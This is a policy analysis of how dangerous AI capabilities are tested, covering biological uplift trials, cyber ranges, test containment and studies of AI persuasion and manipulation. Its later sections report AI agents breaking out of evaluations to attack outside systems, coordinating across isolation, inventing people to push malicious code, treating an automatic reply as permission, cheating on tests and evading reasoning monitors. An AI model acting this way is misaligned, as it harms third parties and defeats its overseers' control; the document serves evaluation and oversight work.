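Anthropic's statements about its newer models sound much more worrying than the trial. In June, for example, it warned that Claude Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones.

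These statements don't contradict Hong and colleagues, whose trial tested novices with models from 2025. The warning about Mythos 5 concerns capable groups with a model from 2026, and "treats as having" describes a precaution, not a finding. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, established this approach. The company ran knowledge questions, virology tasks, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. It could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

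The case that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 rests largely on comparison and expert judgement. Anthropic says that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and still had several of the weaknesses that the company had considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce experts. According to *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic said that another recent model, Opus 5, wastes effort checking its own work and overcomplicates tasks. Users might correct faults like these with better instructions, so the faults are a less secure basis for ruling out a danger than a lack of knowledge would be.

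Anthropic also has evidence about trained people, though it comes from written plans rather than lab work. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with models and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully viable. The result supports the claim that models help people who already have skills, which the trial with novices couldn't test.

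Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators that tested the model before release, but METR assessed its effect on AI research, not on biology. The standard has also changed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on an updated threshold for novel weapons, so the judgements on Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September may rest on different tests.

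### Harmless stand-ins and secret results

Asking volunteers to make a dangerous virus would be irresponsible, so trials use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Hong and colleagues chose cells free of human pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that causes no disease. They also kept the tasks separate, so that the product of one was not an ingredient of the next.

Stand-ins make the results harder to interpret. The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the team simplified the DNA task. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks, could not study between sessions and could not ask anyone for help. Tests with stand-ins also do not measure safeguards, since a model that refuses to discuss a dangerous pathogen may help with a harmless one.

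One reason to keep test questions about biology and chemistry secret is that they could leak into training data. Another is that the questions can be hazardous in themselves, and an answer key written by specialists even more so. Detailed results are sensitive too, because an attacker could learn from them which model to use and which steps still need a skilled person. Before publishing, Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks, and the board approved publication. Two of the trial's funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each had a representative on the board. This is awkward because the results affect the industry, although the funders had no authority over the study's design.

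A regulator needs more detail than the public does. One workable division would be to publish the method, the number of participants and the overall scores, and to show the questions and individual answers only to the AI Office and a few named reviewers.

Tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons also require reviewers with security clearance. In the EU, national authorities vet people for clearance, so the Commission cannot clear a panel member itself. This could leave only a few members eligible to serve as rapporteur for biological tests, and they may not be the ones who know most about designing trials.

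The United Kingdom has chosen to do more of this work in a public institution. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the country's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab might be able to combine classified knowledge with good access to models. But if the companies contribute the full amount, two-thirds of the lab's resources will come from developers whose models it may have to judge.

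### Whether the Act covers specialised biological models

Models other than chatbots also matter here. ESM3, for example, takes part of a protein's sequence, structure or function from a user and fills in the rest. Other models work with whole genomes. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. A test built on written questions would not detect these abilities.

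Whether providers must test these models depends on whether the models count as general-purpose. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, think ESM3 ought to be covered but conclude that it currently isn't. The Act's definition is vague enough to include or exclude it. Under the Act's preamble, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in a certain way, should count as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. An annex on designating models with systemic risk also mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output.

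The Commission's guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside the category. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

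Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

- The Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 as having systemic risk.
- It could drop or loosen the language requirement in its guidelines.
- Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls or the proposed Biotech Act.

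They prefer a combination of the first two, which would be quickest.

They worry most about the small version of ESM3, which anyone can download, but their figure for its training, 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, seems too high. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each piece of training data. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion pieces they mention, that gives about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, well below the guidelines' threshold. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, dropping the language requirement might bring in the large version, which users reach through a filtered service, but leave out the small one, which has no such protection.

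Researchers also disagree about how dangerous these models are. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards an attack easier, but they call their ratings subjective and cite other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk at present. The AI Office could learn something about the risk without settling the legal question, because providers of general-purpose models have to test them with realistic tools, and a specialised biological model could be one of those tools. Such a test could cover a chatbot that can operate ESM3 and explain the results, which is the combination that might help a novice most.

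### What the panel would have to settle

If the scientific panel recommends a method for uplift trials, it will first have to choose the comparison group. Hong and colleagues compared people who had models with people who had an internet free of AI. That measures everything models add, but fewer and fewer people use the internet without AI. Comparing a new model with the best one already available to download would show what a particular release adds, but could miss small increases that accumulate. If five models in a row each raised success by a factor of 1.3 over the last, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would raise it by a factor of 3.7. The panel could ask for both comparisons and base its threshold on the one without AI.

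It would also have to decide how skilled the participants should be. Novices suit a threshold such as CB-1, but a trial with novices can't show whether a model helps a team of experts design something new. The researcher writing for METR expects expert trials to be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in novel research is hard to define, and he wants work on these trials to start now. Participants' skill with models matters too. Four hours of training seems too little for them to represent a determined attacker who has months to practise.

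The endpoint largely determines how many people a trial needs. Completing a whole workflow is closest to the real danger, but so few novices manage it that only a very large trial could detect a moderate effect. If 25% of people could complete an intermediate step without a model, about 55 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling. But people who complete that step may still never finish the workflow. A sensible compromise would be to use an intermediate step, chosen in advance, as the main endpoint and report results for the full workflow beside it.

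The hardest choice is how much uplift should count. A ratio can mislead when success is rare, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is a doubling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers one way to connect a trial with harm. Its forecasters expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Although this is an opinion, it suggests that an uplift of less than fivefold could already matter.

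If the panel set the threshold at a doubling, a trial like the one in 2025 would need about 640 people. It would cost roughly $8 million at the same average cost per person, but probably less because some costs are fixed. No company could fit such a trial into the days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The researcher writing for METR proposes shared trials about every six months, with quicker tests for each new model in between. This would work for models whose providers can still tighten the safeguards after a bad result, but not for models that people have already downloaded.

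## Testing for cyber-attack capability

Biological trials have to use harmless stand-ins, but a cyber tester can build a computer network, fill it with invented files and let a model carry out a real attack on it. Software can usually check whether the attack worked, so the test needs few experts to grade it and costs little to repeat. However, a model that can reach the internet from a test network can also attack other people's computers, and several did so in 2026.

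### From puzzles to whole networks

The capture-the-flag exercise, a type of puzzle from hacking competitions, is the least realistic of the practical tests. The tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", behind a security weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises used by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

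*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticises these exercises as too simple and unrealistic, and says they poorly represent the monitoring that defenders use. Each one tests a narrow skill and is guaranteed to contain a weakness, so the model doesn't have to check whether one exists. To take over the hospital network, a model would have to work out its own route through many computers and keep track of what it had found on each.

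Testers can also ask a model to break into real software. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber skills, uses current off-the-shelf products in its FrontierCyber tests. The testers set a verifiable goal, but they plant no flaw and don't know in advance how the model could reach it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI drew on similar evidence when it placed Astra at its Critical level. It found that the model could break out of a web browser's protections and take full control of a hardened operating system.

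Tests on real software come closer to what skilled attackers do, but failures are hard to interpret because the task may have no solution. When a model succeeds, the tester holds a working attack on software that people use, and has to keep it secret until the manufacturer has fixed the flaw. These tests also may not stay difficult. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

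A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. It tests planning and persistence as well as technical skill. But most ranges are small, and usually nobody defends them.

None of these tests measures what a person could do with the model's help. Measuring that would require an uplift study on a cyber range, comparing people working with and without the model. If 10% of people succeeded alone and 30% with the model, the study would need about 60 people per group to detect the difference. At 20 hours each, the 120 participants would spend 2,400 hours on the attack, which helps explain the appeal of testing models alone.

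If a model can take over a network unaided, the five criminals gain that ability just by starting it. The missing human study therefore matters less for them than for experts, who could correct the model's mistakes and choose better targets.

### Why attack and defence are hard to separate

Defenders and attackers look for the same weaknesses, so a model that finds them can help someone protect data or steal it. When AISI asked several models to examine its own research platform, one found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The route combined five steps, and finding it cost less than £150 in computing. AISI's engineers doubted that a routine review would have found it.

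A high score therefore shows that a model could help attackers, defenders or both, but not which would benefit more. Removing the skill would also make the model worse at protecting networks, so a provider has to control who can use the skill and for what, as OpenAI does by restricting Astra's cyber abilities.

Hiding from security software mostly helps attackers, while repairing a flaw mostly helps the program's owner. Irregular already tests evasion separately. To judge whether a model is likely to help attackers or defenders more, the AI Office could ask for separate scores on evasion and repair, which would be more informative than another overall score for "cyber".

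### Three successes out of ten

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack it, and can use up to 100 million tokens.

Counting steps gives a model credit for partial progress. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The score also depends on how much computing the model can use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on AISI's ranges, found that each doubling of computing improved performance by roughly the same amount. The researchers saw no plateau.

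In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results in May for a later saved version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table adds the exact binomial interval for each success rate.

| Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
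| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and the April version in 3 of 10, but the intervals overlap a lot. If the two versions were equally good, the 9 successes would still split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37 by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples), so the result is weak evidence of improvement. AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. The samples are also too small to show that GPT-5.5 was worse than the newer Mythos Preview.

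The first completion showed that a model could combine separate skills into a whole attack, at least on this network. That was open to doubt before April, but one genuine success is enough to prove it. The low success rate shouldn't reassure defenders if attackers can try again.

In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to read the record of a run before counting it as a genuine success. Completing The Last Ones is also little evidence that a model could attack a better-protected company, because the test is small and deliberately vulnerable and doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm.

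People can easily misread a model's failure on a test. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and the April version of Mythos Preview never completed it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the test hardly measured its ability to attack industrial equipment.

### How fast the scores are rising

AISI estimates trends using a set of shorter tasks, each with an estimate of how long an expert would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, for example, was 16 minutes.

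In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Other groups' figures are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software engineering. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used ten security professionals and a 50% success rate, so its figure isn't directly comparable with AISI's.

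Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends, but the tasks were too easy to show by how much. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, despite a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, one-fortieth of what AISI allowed on its cyber ranges. AISI set the limit because without it the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the results understate what the newest models can do.

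AISI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. People can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a provider that restricts a dangerous skill may delay attackers' access to it by only about half a year.

### A harder network, still without defenders

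On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones, including software that automatically blocks some attacks, and its builders did not plant a route through it. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

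GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out a true success rate much below 74%, so the small number of runs matters less here. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Forty runs would therefore cost roughly $7,000 or $17,000, so cost need not limit evaluators to ten runs.

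*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve them. That is a fair description of the models' ability, but the results could still overstate the danger to a real company because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no passwords. The next version will separately test attacks that start outside and inside the network.

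Zero Energy's most important omission is a security team, as it had no human or AI responders. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, so people watching the network would have had plenty of time to notice something and shut the attacker out. But the models might have worked more quietly if they had faced opposition, so the results don't show whether a security team would have stopped them.

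Peter Haigh of the NCSC says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He cautions that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

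One way to measure the effect of defenders is to run the same attack with and without them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) starts from two existing training exercises, one of which models a technology company with about 20 computers. Without defenders, the attacking agent completed both. That result is useful only as a baseline, because the company's network had weaknesses such as default passwords and passwords staff reused.

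A standard could require tests on cyber ranges both with and without defenders, and ask evaluators to report how long the model worked before the first alarm. Two models that always succeed on an undefended range might differ greatly on that measure. Human defenders are expensive and vary in skill, while automated ones give repeatable results but are perhaps easier to fool. Evaluators could use automated defenders in every defended run and add human defenders in a few.

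### Attacks that left the test

A cyber test can cause the harm it is meant to assess. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models and data (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

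Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company had been running cyber evaluations in a third party's test environment, which a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. The AI Office has since questioned both companies about such incidents.

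AISI's *Incident Report* describes an accident in AISI's own testing. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times using seven models, with the developers' safety filters off and internet access on. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious incident, an AI agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

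The unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of Sol's 35 (3%). These figures are not general rates of misbehaviour, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that another agent had left behind.

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't break out of anything. It also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That explains part of the behaviour, but other agents acted the same way with all the information they needed.

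### What a containment standard should demand

AISI presents its lessons as advice to itself and other evaluators. Those lessons and the other accidents suggest at least four requirements for a standard.

Testers should first verify that the test environment is isolated. Anthropic's case shows that an environment can be open to the internet when it should be closed, so testers should try to connect to outside systems from inside it before every evaluation and after every change to the set-up. They should also check that agents can't reach one another, since agents helped one another in both the OpenAI and AISI cases. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

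Isolating a test from the internet makes it less realistic, because real attackers can go online for tools and information. But AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, and both Astra models still succeeded. Evaluators could supply offline copies of common tools, and allow a live connection only when a test would make no sense without one.

Evaluators also need to monitor a test while it runs. In AISI's incident, the behaviour began on 25 July, but no alarm came until the 28th. Nobody had built a system to watch the evaluation itself, so the alarm came from the institute's general security monitoring. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it. A monitor should check the traffic leaving the test as well as the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when Astra was told to evade monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes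 succeeded.

The protocol should state in advance what will stop a test and who has the authority to stop it. OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra alerts staff who can halt the work. A simple rule would end a run after any attempt to contact an address outside an approved list, and end the whole evaluation if an agent reaches a real person or organisation. Without such a rule, the people who decide whether to stop a test may be those who need its results before a launch.

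Finally, evaluators should notify anyone their test may have affected. Before publishing its account, AISI contacted GitHub, the platform where the agents had approached the software project. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. A standard could set a deadline for these notices. It should also require an external evaluator to tell the model's provider at once, because the provider may be running the same model in other tests.

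These rules would cost money and slow some evaluations. The expense and delay seem justified for models that can carry out whole attacks, but a capture-the-flag exercise with a much weaker model might need only basic isolation. A standard could therefore base the level of containment on the most capable model in the test, and assume that this model is more capable than its last score indicates.

### Whether a model attacks without being asked

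The capability tests described above give a model a target to attack, so they can't show whether it would attack one it hadn't been given. AISI tested this in simulation before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and published the results on 28 September. AISI's tests concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

Help Net Security reports that, with its cyber filters off, Astra completed an attack of this kind on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally attacked others. It often requested permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after writing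 in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

A capability score would not have predicted the unrequested attacks, since Sol carried out some in the simulation despite failing every attempt at Zero Energy. OpenAI's own propensity test, a separate simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Astra receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

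Both findings can be true, because ordinary coding work gives a model fewer reasons to attack anyone than a difficult security task does. AISI's headline rate also includes only completed attacks, so it partly reflects skill. A less capable model might try just as often and fail. A propensity test should therefore report attempts as well as completions, and vary the task and the instructions. According to AISI, the main limit of its test is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour.

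### Europe's plan for its own tests

An EU action plan of July 2026 calls for a European capacity to evaluate models for cybersecurity by 2027 and includes a test platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre. The plan covers what public bodies should build and does not itself add a testing duty for providers.

The Joint Research Centre already helps run the scientific panel's secretariat, so the panel could advise on a protocol and the platform could try it out. But in late November the panel was still deciding what its cyber work would cover, so the platform may have to choose its first methods without an opinion from the panel.

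AISI's experience suggests that one good range won't be enough. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they roughly double in the time it takes to build such a range. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre would need money and staff for a continuing series of ranges, including some well beyond the abilities of current models. They would also need versions of those models without the usual safeguards, and containment good enough to run them safely.

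## Testing for the ability to manipulate people

Software can check more easily whether a model has taken over a network than whether it has manipulated someone. A model can change a person's mind without manipulating them, so testers have to define manipulation before they can measure it. Their definition affects which models look dangerous.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Suppose a chatbot tries to persuade a voter to reject road charges in a national referendum. It could give her accurate figures on what she would pay, tell her that only a selfish person would vote for the charges, or falsely claim that ambulances would have to pay too.

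All three are persuasion, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. The accurate figures are rational persuasion, because the voter can examine them and make up her own mind. The appeal to guilt is manipulation, which bypasses a person's ability to reason. The lie about ambulances is deception, a kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

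The Code of Practice defines harmful manipulation differently. Its definition covers "strategic distortion" through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", and places particular emphasis on long conversations and on influence that people can't reasonably detect. Because it includes persuasion, the definition might cover even a chatbot that gives only accurate figures, depending on what "distortion" means. The definition doesn't explain that term.

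The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a civil-society group, wants the official list of risks to name concrete threats to elections, such as fake messages that discourage people from voting. Testers could build a test around a named threat much more easily than around "distortion".

Testers can measure outcomes (changes in what people believe or do) or means (such as lies and appeals to guilt). If they measure only outcomes, a model that persuades people with good evidence looks as dangerous as one that tricks them. Measuring only means would count clumsy attempts that fool nobody. Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue for measuring both because they think an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails.

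### What each method can measure

| Method | How it works | Main cost | How well the result carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and simulated users | A model tries to influence another model that plays a person | Computing | Poorly, because the simulated person may not react as a real one would |
| Attitude experiment | People rate an opinion before and after talking to the model | About £3 in pay for a 14-minute conversation | Fairly well for people who would have such a conversation |
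| Experiment with real stakes | People also decide whether to give up money or sign something | The same, plus the money at stake | Better, though the stakes are small |
| Field data | Researchers study real campaigns or a provider's usage records | Getting access, and separating the model's effect from everything else | Very well, but often too late to prevent harm |
| Coding of conversations | Experts mark the manipulative tactics in a transcript | Experts' time | Well for what the model tries, but not for whether it works |

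Testing on simulated users costs less than testing on real people and harms nobody, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a model manipulates real people. Akbulut and colleagues compared the two in conversations about public policy. When the researchers told the model to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated users contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. When they gave it a goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, since the researchers could let the model behave worse when no person was involved.

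Coding conversations for manipulative tactics is less reliable in difficult cases. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear cases, but with ordinary human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Experts agreed with the model more often than with the ordinary raters on the difficult cases, but their agreement with the model was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because experts can't yet apply these labels consistently to borderline replies, a regulator shouldn't attach much weight to small differences in how often models are found to use these tactics.

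Field data could help most in measuring reach, because a provider's records could show how many people discuss politics with its model and for how long, which no experiment can.

### How far models move political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across conditions, the models moved people's ratings by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people's ratings by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

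The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, but it also made some models less accurate. When a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 followed this instruction, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

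An evaluator who only tells a model to be persuasive will understate its ability, since telling it to use facts was 27% more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a "reward model" to predict which of several draft replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9.

A second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with human persuaders. These included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues, and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political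 topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | Models' lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |

The team then let 43 of the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The models still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited a model to the debaters' speed and approximate message length. Unconstrained models wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

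The models' main advantage seems to be that they can fit more claims into a conversation. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted the size of the shift in participants' views very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

This makes the line between persuasion and manipulation harder to draw. Giving evidence is the textbook case of rational persuasion, but only when the listener can examine it. A person who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes, roughly the models' average, can't check most of them. None of the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues look for covers giving people more claims than they can check.

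In a separate experiment, 2,888 people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, but they had to type to strangers and couldn't paste in prepared text. They might do better in person, which is how they normally do much of their work.

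### Manipulation in politics, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. The model argued for one side. The researchers either told it to use manipulative tactics or gave it only a goal and told it not to deceive. The control group read cards that argued for one side.

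The table shows how many of the people who started on the other side switched, calculated from the study's counts. The last column is the odds of switching after talking to the model told to manipulate, divided by the odds after reading the cards, so 1 would mean no difference.

| Subject | Cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
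| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |

In policy and finance, telling the model to manipulate made little difference to how many people switched, although it more than tripled the share of replies with a manipulative tactic in the policy conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, but the model may have used these appeals more on people who were already resisting. Even so, a provider could not use either a count of tactics or a measure of outcomes as a substitute for the other.

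Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 40% of people agreed to sign a petition after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 34% after the cards. The difference in donations to a political group was not statistically significant. In finance, 62% put some of a bonus into their chosen investment, compared with 52%.

The cards in the health experiment were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they contained reviews that supposedly came from other users, so the results are less reassuring than they look. The choice of control group also matters in the other studies. Akbulut and colleagues measured how much a chat adds to one-sided reading material, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with no persuasion at all, so readers can't use the two teams' figures to rank the models.

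### Whether the effects last, and whether personalisation helps

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 project, the researchers contacted people again after 5 to 10 months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on donations when people made a new choice about four and a half months later.

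So one conversation has a small effect that lasts for most of a year. The follow-up suggests that people had changed their minds and weren't just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. Whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect is unknown, which matters for assistants that people use every day.

The Code names personalisation, but it had little effect in the 2025 experiments. Giving models information about a participant, such as age, party and reasons for holding an opinion, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones. The 2025 finding also may not hold for an assistant with years of someone's private conversations, which would have far more information about that person than these models had.

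### From one conversation to a referendum

Suppose that 10 million people can vote in the referendum on road charges, and a campaign uses a chatbot to argue against the charges. The average change in opinion across all voters is

reach × attention × shift per conversation × share remaining on voting day × share that survives the other side's messages

The middle values below give 0.40 × 0.05 × 10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.04 points on the 100-point scale. The last column shows the result when only one factor changes. The ranges for the shift and its decay roughly follow the experiments, and the other ranges are invented.

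| Factor | Middle value | Range | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: voters who get an invitation to chat | 40% | 4–80% | 0.004–0.08 |
| Attention: those who then have a full conversation | 5% | 0.5–25% | 0.004–0.2 |
| Shift per conversation | 10 points | 5–16 points | 0.02–0.064 |
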